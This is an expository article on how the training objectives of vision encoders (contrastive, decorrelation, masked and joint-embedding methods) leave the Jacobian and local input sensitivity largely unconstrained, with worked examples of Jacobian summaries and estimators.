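# How training objectives shape the local sensitivity of learned encoders to input changes

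## Encoders, their training losses and the Jacobian

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a vector of fixed length called its embedding. It is a function f that maps n input numbers to m output numbers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, one for each colour channel of each pixel. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this research, maps these to an embedding with m = 2,048. Engineers then build classifiers, search tools and other systems that use the embedding instead of the pixels.

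Training sets an encoder's parameters by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some task. For many modern encoders, the task concerns where embeddings lie relative to one another. For instance, two crops of the same photograph should land close together, and a different photograph should land elsewhere. The arrangement of a whole dataset's embeddings is the encoder's global geometry. Its local sensitivity is how far, and in which directions, an embedding moves when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes that movement to first order. It is not obvious how much a loss written in terms of global geometry also determines local sensitivity.

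### Views, positive pairs and the projection head

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without human labels, using pairs of inputs, called positive pairs, that the loss treats as equivalent. SimCLR, the method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), makes these pairs by randomly altering two copies of each training image separately. It takes a random crop of each copy, resizes the crop to the original dimensions, distorts the colours, and then applies a Gaussian blur. These alterations are called augmentations, and the two altered copies are called views. All views of other images in the batch serve as negatives, so in a batch of 8,192 images, each view has one positive partner and 16,382 negatives.

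The choice of augmentations strongly affects what the network learns. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network trained on crops alone can match crops of the same image by colour and learn little else, because different crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and colour histograms are enough to tell images apart. Distorting the colours prevents this. A crop has only a position, a size and a shape, and a colour distortion has a handful of settings, so the views of one image differ along few directions (the augmentation directions) compared with the 150,528 in which its pixels could change.

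SimCLR also places a small second network g, the projection head, between the encoder f and the loss. Training computes the loss on g(f(x)), but users keep only f afterwards. A linear classifier trained on f(x) scored more than ten percentage points higher than one trained on g(f(x)). Chen and colleagues attributed this to information that the head discards. To check, they trained further networks to identify transformations of the image from either f(x) or g(f(x)). Networks given f(x) distinguished an original from a copy with added Gaussian noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for networks given g(f(x)) and 50% for guessing. For rotation, the figures were 67.6%, 25.6% and 25%. So the encoder stayed responsive to changes that were barely detectable after the head, and any constraint from the loss applies to the two networks combined.

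Papers differ in what they call an "embedding". *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) calls the encoder's output a representation and uses "embedding" only for the head's output, whereas *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls the encoder's output, f(x), the embedding.

### The contrastive loss

The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, got its name from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form now usual for images, the network first scales every output vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Take one view as the anchor. Let s₊ be its similarity to its positive partner and s₁, …, s_M its similarities to M negatives. The loss is

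L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_M/τ) ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner when it has to pick it out of M + 1 candidates.

The loss for an anchor depends only on its similarities to the positive and the negatives and on the temperature τ. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8, the two negatives have 0.2 and −0.4, and τ = 0.5. The three exponentials are exp(1.6) = 4.95, exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(−0.8) = 0.45, which sum to 6.89. The positive gets probability 4.95/6.89 = 0.72, and the loss is −log 0.72 = 0.33. Raising the positive's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.28. Lowering the nearer negative's similarity from 0.2 to 0 reduces the loss from 0.33 to 0.26, while lowering the farther one's from −0.4 to −0.6 reduces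 it only to 0.31, so negatives closer to the anchor repel it more strongly. With τ = 0.1, the original similarities give a loss of about 0.002, and training can lower this anchor's loss very little further.

Van den Oord and colleagues motivated the loss with information theory. Minimising it maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two members of a pair, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this explanation in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and their corrected version, which estimates it far better, did not produce better encoders.

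A geometric account has held up better. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches a sum of two terms:

−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + E_x log E_x′ exp( f(x)·f(x′)/τ )

Here f includes any projection head, E is an average, x and y form a positive pair, and x′ is an input drawn independently of x. The first term is smallest exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding, a property called alignment. The second is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere, a property called uniformity, provided that some encoder can achieve this. The gap between the real loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Wang and Isola also trained encoders with InfoNCE replaced by two simpler measures,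 the average distance within positive pairs and the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²), where t is a positive constant. These encoders did as well or better on later tasks, which suggests that the split captures most of what the loss does in practice.

No encoder can have both properties perfectly on a finite training set, since perfect alignment leaves one point per image and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Lu and Steinerberger that InfoNCE over n images reaches its minimum when positive partners have the same embedding and the embeddings of any two different images have similarity −1/(n − 1). For three images, the embeddings are three vectors at 120 degrees to one another.

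### Other objectives

Supervised classification is the older way to train an encoder. People label the images, a linear layer turns each embedding into class scores, and the loss falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. Methods that use neither labels nor negatives need another way to prevent collapse, in which every input gets the same embedding or the embeddings fill only a few of the available dimensions.

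Decorrelation methods do this with batch statistics. Barlow Twins (Zbontar et al.) computes the correlation between each output coordinate for one view and each coordinate for the other, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Pushing the diagonal entries towards 1 makes the two views agree, and pushing the rest towards 0 keeps coordinates from duplicating one another. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses three terms: the mean squared distance between views, a penalty when the standard deviation of any coordinate falls below 1, and a penalty on the covariance between coordinates.

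Clustering and self-distillation methods compare assignments instead of vectors. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) presented SwAV, in which the network predicts from one view which learned cluster centres the other view belongs to. SwAV prevents collapse by dividing each batch equally among the centres. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented DINO, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. DINO prevents collapse by centring and sharpening the teacher's output.

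*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides about 75% of an image's patches, encodes the rest and uses a small decoder to reconstruct the pixels of the hidden patches.

Image-text matching also uses the contrastive loss, but pairs each image with a caption instead of a second view of the same image. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs. With batches of 32,768 pairs, the loss raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The only augmentation was a random crop.

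A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the embedding of one view from that of another. LeJEPA, Balestriero and LeCun's version, prevents collapse by pushing the overall distribution of embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. It projects the embeddings onto many directions and tests each projection against a normal distribution.

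### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

For a small change d to an input x, the encoder's output is approximately

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J(x)d

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. It has one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. For ResNet-50 at the usual resolution this makes some 308 million entries, with different values at every image.

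Suppose an encoder has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian J at x has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The input changes d of length 0.01 form a small circle around x. J makes a step along (1, 1) three times as long without changing its direction, and it leaves a step along (1, −1) unchanged. Steps in other directions are stretched by factors between 1 and 3. For example, (0.01, 0) becomes (0.02, 0.01), which is about 2.2 times as long. The circle therefore becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 0.03 and 0.01. The stretching factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of J. Every matrix has singular values and perpendicular input directions to which they apply, but the axes of the ellipse generally point in different directions from the steps that produced them.

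The Jacobian's largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most that any small input change can be amplified. Other summaries, such as the condition number and the effective rank, describe how evenly the stretching is spread over directions. If a singular value is zero, the input can change in the corresponding direction without changing the embedding, to first order. A ResNet-50 has 148,480 more input dimensions than output dimensions, so at every image at least that many independent directions have no first-order effect, regardless of how the network was trained.

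An encoder can respond to input changes that a projection head removes before the loss is computed. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of encoder and head together is the head's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's. If the head adds the two outputs of the example above, a step along (1, −1) leaves the head's output unchanged, so the loss does not change either, even though the encoder still responds to that step at full length.

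The Lipschitz constant extends the Jacobian's description of sensitivity at a single point to a whole region. It is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every two inputs x and y in the region. L depends on the region chosen. For the function x², it is 2 between 0 and 1, and 6 between 0 and 3. For a differentiable encoder on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), L is the smallest number that the Jacobian's spectral norm never exceeds there. Scaling embeddings to unit length does not bound L. Two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, but if their inputs differ by only 0.001, the ratio of output distance to input distance can still reach 2,000.

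### The claim under examination

None of the losses above contains J(x). They are computed from embeddings, or from class scores or pixels that are computed from embeddings. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) conclude that existing losses "explicitly constrain embedding geometry but leave the local input-output mapping unconstrained". In their detailed analysis, however, they describe the Jacobian as weakly constrained, rather than unconstrained, under most objectives, and they say that decorrelation losses are an exception because they act on it directly.

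A classifier's robustness guarantee depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. Suppose a linear classifier on top of the encoder scores the correct class 0.3 above the runner-up, and the weight vectors of the two classes differ by a vector of length 1. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant around the image is 3, no change to the pixels of length less than 0.1 can reverse the decision. If the constant is 300, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.001, even though the embedding, margin and accuracy on unaltered images are the same. A loss that does not constrain the Jacobian would therefore not control the size of this guarantee.

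The claim matters just as much to anyone who compares encoders by their embeddings, as researchers normally do. They train a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, or measure the embeddings' uniformity or the spectrum of their covariance, and all of these methods use the encoder's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. This practice has theoretical support, since Balestriero and LeCun prove, under their assumptions, that an isotropic Gaussian distribution of embeddings minimises the expected error on later tasks. But when Chung and Kim tested how well 26 pretrained vision encoders tell apart images with the same shapes in different positions, measures of global geometry barely predicted performance, and a measure taken from the Jacobian did much better. If the claim holds, two encoders can score identically on every such test of their embeddings and still respond quite differently to a slight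 change in any one of the images.

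## How local sensitivity is measured

The Jacobian of a ResNet-50 encoder has 2,048 singular values at each image. Researchers usually reduce them to one number, and which number is suitable depends on the question. Below, the singular values are written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, where r is the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

### Five summaries of the singular values

The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²), measures average sensitivity. For an input step of length 1 in a random direction, the squared length of the embedding's first-order response is on average ‖J‖_F²/n, where n is the input dimension. The norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, chose it to measure a classifier's instability because larger entries mean larger shifts in the output.

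The spectral norm, σ₁, measures sensitivity only in the worst-case direction. The other singular values could be nearly as large as σ₁ or all zero.

The condition number, σ₁/σ_r, measures how evenly an encoder responds to changes in different input directions. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2026), in *Beyond Objective Expressivity*, use it for encoders that learn from three kinds of data at once. They state that a step of length δ moves the embedding by at least σ_r δ. This lower limit fails for typical image encoders because some input directions have no first-order effect on the embedding. A single singular value close to zero also makes the condition number very large, regardless of the others.

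The Jacobian effective rank (JER) measures how many directions carry the sensitivity. Chung and Kim define it as (σ₁ + … + σ_r)² / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²). It is 1 if a single direction carries all of the sensitivity and r if all directions carry equal shares. Other definitions of effective rank give different numbers for the same matrix, so scores are comparable only when computed with the same formula.

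The log-volume, log σ₁ + … + log σ_r, measures how much the encoder expands or shrinks a small volume around the input. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, call it the JEPA-SCORE and use it to estimate how common an input is in the training data. To spread embeddings evenly, the encoder has to stretch regions where training inputs are dense and compress regions where they are sparse. On synthetic data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the dimension and the number of samples. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells but treats it only as a relative measure, because these data don't fully meet the assumptions behind the density estimate.

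The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1.4, 0.2) show how far the summaries can disagree. Each matrix scales the two input axes by the numbers in brackets.

| Summary | What it measures | diag(1, 1) | diag(1.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | average sensitivity | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Spectral norm | worst case | 1 | 1.4 |
| Condition number | balance | 1 | 7 |
| JER | number of directions | 2 | 1.28 |
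| Log-volume | change of volume | 0 | −1.27 |

Random noise moves both embeddings equally far on average. An adversary who can choose the direction gets a 40% larger response from diag(1.4, 0.2), so it is the more sensitive of the two by spectral norm. It is the less sensitive by log-volume, because it shrinks areas to 28% of their size. None of the five summaries shows which directions are sensitive. For example, diag(1.4, 0.2) and diag(0.2, 1.4) have the same values on all five, but a step along the first axis moves the first embedding seven times as far as the second.

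### The pullback metric

The matrix g = JᵀJ keeps the input directions. For a small step d, the squared distance that the embedding moves is

‖Jd‖² = dᵀJᵀJd = dᵀg d

so g defines a distance between neighbouring inputs, namely the distance between their embeddings. Geometers call it the pullback metric. For the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), g has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). A step of (0.01, 0) therefore has squared length 5 × 0.0001 and length 0.022. The eigenvalues of g are the squares of the singular values, here 9 and 1. The largest is the squared spectral norm, as Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) note in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*. The square root of the determinant, here 3, is the factor by which the encoder magnifies small areas, and its logarithm is the log-volume.

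An image encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has a degenerate g, which assigns length zero to some steps. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) handled this in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* by multiplying only the non-zero eigenvalues. They tracked the magnification factor while classifiers trained. On a two-dimensional task with a wavy boundary between classes, the factor had no clear relation to the boundary at first, but by the end of training it was largest near the boundary. In a ResNet-34 trained on small photographs, magnification along a straight path from a horse image to a frog image peaked around the point where the prediction switched. It also rose near misplaced boundaries, but not between correctly classified images of the same class.

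Training thus changes where an encoder is sensitive as well as how sensitive it is overall. But the evidence for images comes from thin slices of input space, and the images in those slices are pixel-by-pixel blends that don't look like natural photographs.

### Scale and normalisation

Multiplying every embedding by a constant c > 0 multiplies every singular value by c. The Frobenius and spectral norms scale by the same factor, and the log-volume changes by r log c. The condition number and JER do not change, because c cancels. Yang and colleagues observe that a classifier trained on the embeddings can compensate for a global rescaling, so the rescaling makes the encoder no more or less useful. Comparing the norms of two encoders therefore means little unless their embeddings have a common scale.

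A Jacobian's norm also depends on the units of the input. Standard preprocessing for ImageNet models divides each colour channel by about 0.225, so the norm with respect to raw pixel values between 0 and 1 is about 4.4 times the norm with respect to the preprocessed values.

The scaling to unit length in contrastive losses, z = f/‖f‖, changes the Jacobian by more than a constant. If a small input step changes f by df, then the length ‖f‖ changes by zᵀdf, the part of df that points along z. The quotient rule gives

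dz = df/‖f‖ − f(zᵀdf)/‖f‖² = (I − zzᵀ) df/‖f‖

and substituting df = J dx shows that the Jacobian of the normalised embedding is

J_z = (I − zzᵀ) J/‖f‖

where I is the identity matrix. *VOLTA* (2026) gives the same derivation for the normalisation step. The factor I − zzᵀ deletes any movement towards or away from the origin and keeps the movement along the sphere. Dividing by ‖f‖ means that long embeddings turn less for the same displacement, which *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) illustrates by showing that cosine similarity is less steep at larger norms.

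Suppose the encoder with Jacobian rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the embedding (5, 0) at x. Normalising deletes the first row and divides the second by 5, leaving the single row (0.2, 0.4). The spectral norm falls from 3 to 0.45 and JER falls from 1.6 to 1. A step along (2, −1) now has no effect, because it changed only the embedding's length. A global rescaling does not affect JER, but normalising the embeddings can, so researchers should specify which output a reported value describes.

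Normalisation may also explain a difference that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found between two self-supervised methods. Encoders trained with Barlow Twins magnified areas near the boundaries of a linear classifier fitted to their embeddings, but SimCLR encoders showed no clear pattern. They suspect that straight-line distance is the wrong measure for SimCLR, whose loss depends only on the directions of the embeddings, but they did not test this.

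### Estimation without forming the Jacobian

The full Jacobian is often too large to store. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, calculate that the Jacobian of a network that turns one 1024-by-1024 colour image into another would occupy nearly 40 terabytes. The Jacobian of a ResNet-50 encoder takes only about 1.2 gigabytes per image, but computing it row by row requires 2,048 backward passes.

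Automatic differentiation, which supplies gradients during training, can multiply J by a vector without forming J. A forward pass computes the Jacobian-vector product Jv, the embedding's response to a step v. A backward pass computes Jᵀu, the gradient of u·f(x) with respect to the input. All the usual estimators combine these two operations.

Random probes are enough to estimate the Frobenius norm. If the entries of v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of ‖Jv‖² is σ₁² + … + σ_r², the squared norm, so averaging ‖Jv‖² over several draws gives an estimate of it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes this procedure and a version with random vectors in output space, which Hoffman and colleagues also use. The error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of probes, starting from a level that depends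 on the singular values. The standard deviation of a single normal probe is 3% of the true squared norm if 2,048 singular values are equal, but 139% for diag(1.4, 0.2). Encoders that concentrate their sensitivity in a few directions therefore need more probes for the same accuracy.

A random probe gives a valid lower bound on the spectral norm, as *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) notes, but a very poor one. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/388 along any particular direction. If an encoder amplified one direction a hundredfold and ignored all others, its spectral norm would be 100, but a random unit step would typically move its output by only about 0.26.

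Power iteration improves the bound by turning the probe vector v toward the direction that J stretches most. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes the loop: compute Jv, rescale the result to length 1, multiply it by Jᵀ, rescale again, and repeat. Apart from the rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value comes to dominate. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), starting from v = (1, 0), the successive estimates of the largest singular value are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00, and the true value is 3. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) recommends the Lanczos algorithm instead, which generally converges much faster with similar computation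 per step.

The condition number and the log-volume are harder to estimate because they depend on the smallest singular values. Rheude and colleagues measure the gain ‖Jv‖²/‖v‖² along several random directions and take the lowest and highest, but they say that these do not estimate the extreme singular values. For the log-volume, *LeCellModel* replaces any singular value below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. Each replaced value contributes −16.1 to the sum, and the total depends heavily on the chosen minimum.

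Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, avoid the small values by keeping only the k largest, which they find with random probes and power iteration. Their error bound has one term for inaccuracy in the values they keep and another for the values they discard, and the second can stay large even if the first is zero. About ten values were enough to steer an image generator towards rare images, but the sum of their logarithms is not the log-volume of the whole Jacobian.

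### Why 32 probes cap JER at 32

Chung and Kim estimate JER at 100 images, using 32 random, mutually perpendicular input directions at each. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, then JV has 32 columns and at most 32 non-zero singular values, however many J has. For any k singular values,

(σ₁ + … + σ_k)² ≤ k(σ₁² + … + σ_k²)

with equality only when all are equal, so the estimate cannot exceed 32. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 input directions and a ResNet-50 embedding could respond to 2,048 independent ones, but the score would still stop at 32.

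The ceiling also shrinks the differences between scores below it. With plain random probes, an encoder with 32 equally strong directions would score about 23, one with 100 about 29, and one with 2,000 almost 32. Untrained networks averaged 30.9 in Chung and Kim's tests, which is too close to the ceiling to tell how many directions those networks respond to. A low score is more informative because it occurs only when a few directions dominate.

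It is less clear exactly what the 32 values represent, because parts of Chung and Kim's appendix mention five power iterations, while the description of the implementation mentions only products with random vectors. With the iterations, the probes turn towards the strongest directions, and the result approximates the effective rank of J's 32 largest singular values. Without them, the result describes J on a random 32-dimensional subspace of the input space. The maximum score is 32 in both cases, but an encoder with 100 equally strong directions would score 32 with the iterations and 29 without them. The measurement takes five to ten minutes per encoder on one GPU, compared with a few seconds for statistics of the embeddings.

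### Derivatives and finite changes

The Jacobian J at x accurately predicts the effect of a step d only if J changes little between x and x + d. For a step of any size, the exact change in the embedding is the average of J over the straight line from x to x + d, multiplied by d. Many encoders use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, so J is constant within each region of input space and changes abruptly at the borders between regions.

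A small Jacobian at an image does not guarantee that the embedding is stable nearby, and a large one does not mean that a visible change to the image will move the embedding far. For example, the function max(0, 100(x − 0.01)) has derivative 0 at x = 0, but increasing x to 0.02 raises the function from 0 to 1. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) has derivative 10 at x = 0, but it always stays between −0.01 and 0.01.

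A robustness guarantee needs the Lipschitz constant of a whole region. Yang and colleagues derive a robustness bound from the largest spectral norm within a ball around the image, but in practice they use only the norm at the image itself, because searching the ball takes too much computation. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review the alternatives in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Searching for the input with the steepest gradient gives only a lower bound unless the search finds the true maximum. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is often loose. For example, if one layer applies diag(10, 0.1) and the next applies diag(0.1, 10), they cancel and the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. At the borders between ReLU regions, where no derivative exists, Luo and colleagues use a generalised gradient that includes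 the limits of the gradients on all sides.

Estimates from finite noise lie between these approaches. Scarvelis and Solomon add random noise with standard deviation s to the input, measure the squared change in the output, and divide it by s². For small s, the average of this ratio approximates the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian without computing derivatives. For larger s, it measures a different quantity, the average response over a neighbourhood of the input, which may be closer to what a user cares about.

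A language model's output has no derivative with respect to its input text, because a word cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Some researchers instead differentiate with respect to the vectors inside the network. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) computes the Jacobian from a language model's internal vector at one position and layer to its vector at a later layer. It distinguishes steps that stay on the surface where such vectors normally lie from steps that leave it. However, a small step from an internal vector may not correspond to any actual text.

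The other substitute is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers with respect to this distance. Since a chain of single edits connects any two strings, the constant is the largest change in output that one edit can cause. The constant bounds the response to real changes of text, but the distance treats a corrected typo and an inserted "not" as equally small.

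### Similar measures that describe something else

The covariance rank of embeddings counts the dimensions that a dataset's embeddings fill. Chung and Kim compute it with the same formula as JER, but from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The two measures can differ sharply. For example, if an encoder returns its two inputs unchanged, its Jacobian is diag(1, 1) everywhere, so JER is 2. But if the first input varies evenly between 0 and 100 in the dataset and the second between 0 and 1, the variance along the first axis is 10,000 times that along the second, so the covariance rank is almost exactly 1.

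Local intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions that the embeddings fill near a given embedding. As a proxy, Chung and Kim measure how evenly an embedding's nearest neighbours spread in different directions. This differs from local sensitivity because the neighbours are embeddings of other images, whose pixels may be completely different. The result also depends on which images the dataset contains. If natural images near x vary in only three ways, their embeddings locally fill at most three dimensions, even if the encoder would respond to 2,000 kinds of noise.

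Flatness in weight space concerns changes to the network's parameters while the inputs stay fixed. Researchers measure it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Some terms are used for both weight and input sensitivity, which can be confusing. For example, *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) uses power iteration to find the spectral norm of a Jacobian, but this Jacobian describes how one training step responds to a change in the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next does not affect any embedding or input Jacobian, but it changes the Hessian.

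## What a contrastive loss leaves free

The InfoNCE loss depends only on the encoder's embeddings of the inputs sampled during training. Two encoders that agree on all of those embeddings have the same loss, even if their derivatives differ. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding c sin(2πx) to an encoder's output changes none of the training embeddings, because the sine is zero at every whole number, but it adds 2πc to the slope at each of them, and c can be arbitrarily large.

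Unlimited data would remove only part of this freedom. Two smooth encoders that agree on a continuous range of inputs also have the same slopes in the directions along which those inputs vary, but their slopes can differ in every other direction. For example, if all training inputs have the form (x, y, 0), adding c times the third coordinate to an output changes no training embedding but changes the output's slope in the third direction by c. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a lower-dimensional set, called the data manifold. If they do, an image encoder has many directions like this third one.

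A low loss does not imply small slopes, even in the directions that the data cover. Two encoders can have exactly the same loss but give almost every input a different embedding. Slopes can also differ greatly between encoders that give every input nearly the same embedding.

### The same loss with different slopes

Take inputs (x, y) that are uniform on a unit square with wrapped edges, so that a point leaving on the right re-enters on the left. The augmentation shifts x by a random amount and leaves y alone. For any whole number m of at least 1, let the encoder be

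f_m(x, y) = (cos 2πmy, sin 2πmy)

which is the point on the unit circle at angle 2πmy. As y goes from 0 to 1, the embedding travels around the circle m times at constant speed.

Two views of the same input share y, so they have the same embedding and alignment is perfect for every m. The embeddings are also uniform on the circle for every m, because y is uniform and the speed is constant. InfoNCE therefore always compares a random point on the circle with an exact copy of it as the positive and M independent random points as the negatives. The loss is the same for every m, whatever the temperature or number of negatives. In Wang and Isola's limit of many negatives, it is also the lowest loss an encoder onto the circle can have.

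The slope in y is 2πm, which is about 6 for m = 1 and 628 for m = 100. Increasing y by 0.005 rotates the f₁ embedding by 1.8 degrees and the f₁₀₀ embedding by 180 degrees. If a later task is to classify whether y is below one half, f₁ puts the two classes on opposite halves of the circle, where a linear classifier can separate them. With f₁₀₀, each class covers the whole circle fifty times, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

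Calder and Lee (2025), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through Variational Analysis and Neural Network Optimization Perspectives*, generalize this example. They prove that once an encoder gives all views of an input the same embedding, the SimCLR loss depends only on the distribution of the embeddings, not on which input has which embedding. They derive similar results for VICReg and for BYOL, another method without negatives.

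The encoder f₁₀₀ gives many different inputs the same embedding, but a steep encoder can also give every input a different embedding. Suppose a perfectly aligned encoder spreads its embeddings uniformly over an ordinary sphere, and we then rotate each embedding about the vertical axis by an angle of k times its height. This twist only turns each horizontal ring of the sphere, so the distribution stays uniform and the loss stays the same. The twist is also invertible. At the equator, however, an input change that used to move the embedding a short way north now also moves it k times as far sideways. With k = 100, the encoder has become about 100 times as sensitive to that change.

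The twist does not raise the loss only because positive partners coincide. If they had slightly different heights, a strong twist would pull them apart and raise the loss. This is why theorems on recovering the true factors behind the data assume that positive pairs vary in all of those factors.

### Ripples

Real encoders do not align views perfectly, but a second construction works for any encoder. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to one output coordinate, where x is one of the input numbers, moves each embedding by no more than 0.001. The added term's derivative is 10 cos(10,000x), so that coordinate's slope in x changes by up to 10.

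The loss barely changes. Each cosine similarity changes by at most about 0.002, so the gap between the positive's similarity and any negative's changes by at most 0.004, and InfoNCE changes by at most 0.004/τ, or 0.008 at a temperature of 0.5. A ripple of height 0.000001 and frequency one billion would lower this bound to 0.000008 while changing the slope by up to 1,000. So even a loss arbitrarily close to its minimum places no upper limit on the Jacobian.

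The same holds along augmentation directions, even though the loss compares views that differ along them. Suppose views differ in x and the original encoder ignored x. Adding the first ripple raises the slope in x from zero to as much as 10, but the encoder still maps two views of an image to within 0.002 of each other. Raising the ripple's frequency makes it steeper but cannot push the outputs further apart than this. Alignment penalises the slope only if views differ by much less than the ripple's wavelength, here about 0.0006, and ordinary crops and colour distortions change an image far more than that.

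### Low loss and useless embeddings

Several theorems show that an encoder can minimize the loss without being useful. Calder and Lee consider encoders that give all views of an input the same embedding and map the dataset to evenly spaced points on the sphere. Every such encoder is a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, regardless of how the data are structured. On the circle, the loss falls as the number of points grows and then levels off. So for a dataset of four tight clusters, an encoder that scatters each cluster around the whole circle can still reach the minimum.

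*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by shuffling embeddings between images. Suppose that no view could have come from two different images. We can then take any encoder and give the views of one photograph the embeddings that belonged to the views of another. The loss does not change, because positive partners are as close as before and the set of embeddings is the same. The paper proves that some encoder shuffled in this way leaves a linear classifier barely better than guessing on a two-class task, provided that the embeddings have few dimensions compared with the number of images. Shuffling can also produce steep slopes, because two nearly identical photographs may end up with unrelated embeddings, and a continuous encoder must then change rapidly somewhere between them.

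Standard augmentations nearly meet the condition. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 images of the same class a SimCLR view came from, and it was right for more than 99.5% of new views.

Limiting the functions that the encoder can compute makes a guarantee possible. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, study encoders whose outputs are lists of +1s and −1s, on data that form clusters. They assume that no allowed function can split a cluster without also separating some image from one of its own views. They also assume that some allowed encoder gives each cluster a single embedding and uses all possible embeddings equally often. At a low enough temperature, the encoders that minimise InfoNCE are then exactly those with this property. If every function is allowed, however, the same loss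 has, on some datasets, a minimiser with an error of at least 50% on a two-class task, no matter what classifier one puts on top. Because the encoders' outputs are discrete, they have no useful derivatives, so the theorem concerns only which inputs share an embedding.

Saunshi and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the choice of network. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation multiplies the other entries by a single random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves their signs, so one can still tell which input each view came from.

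| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, the linear network had the highest loss and the best accuracy. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, improved the multilayer network's accuracy by 15 percentage points with almost no change in loss.

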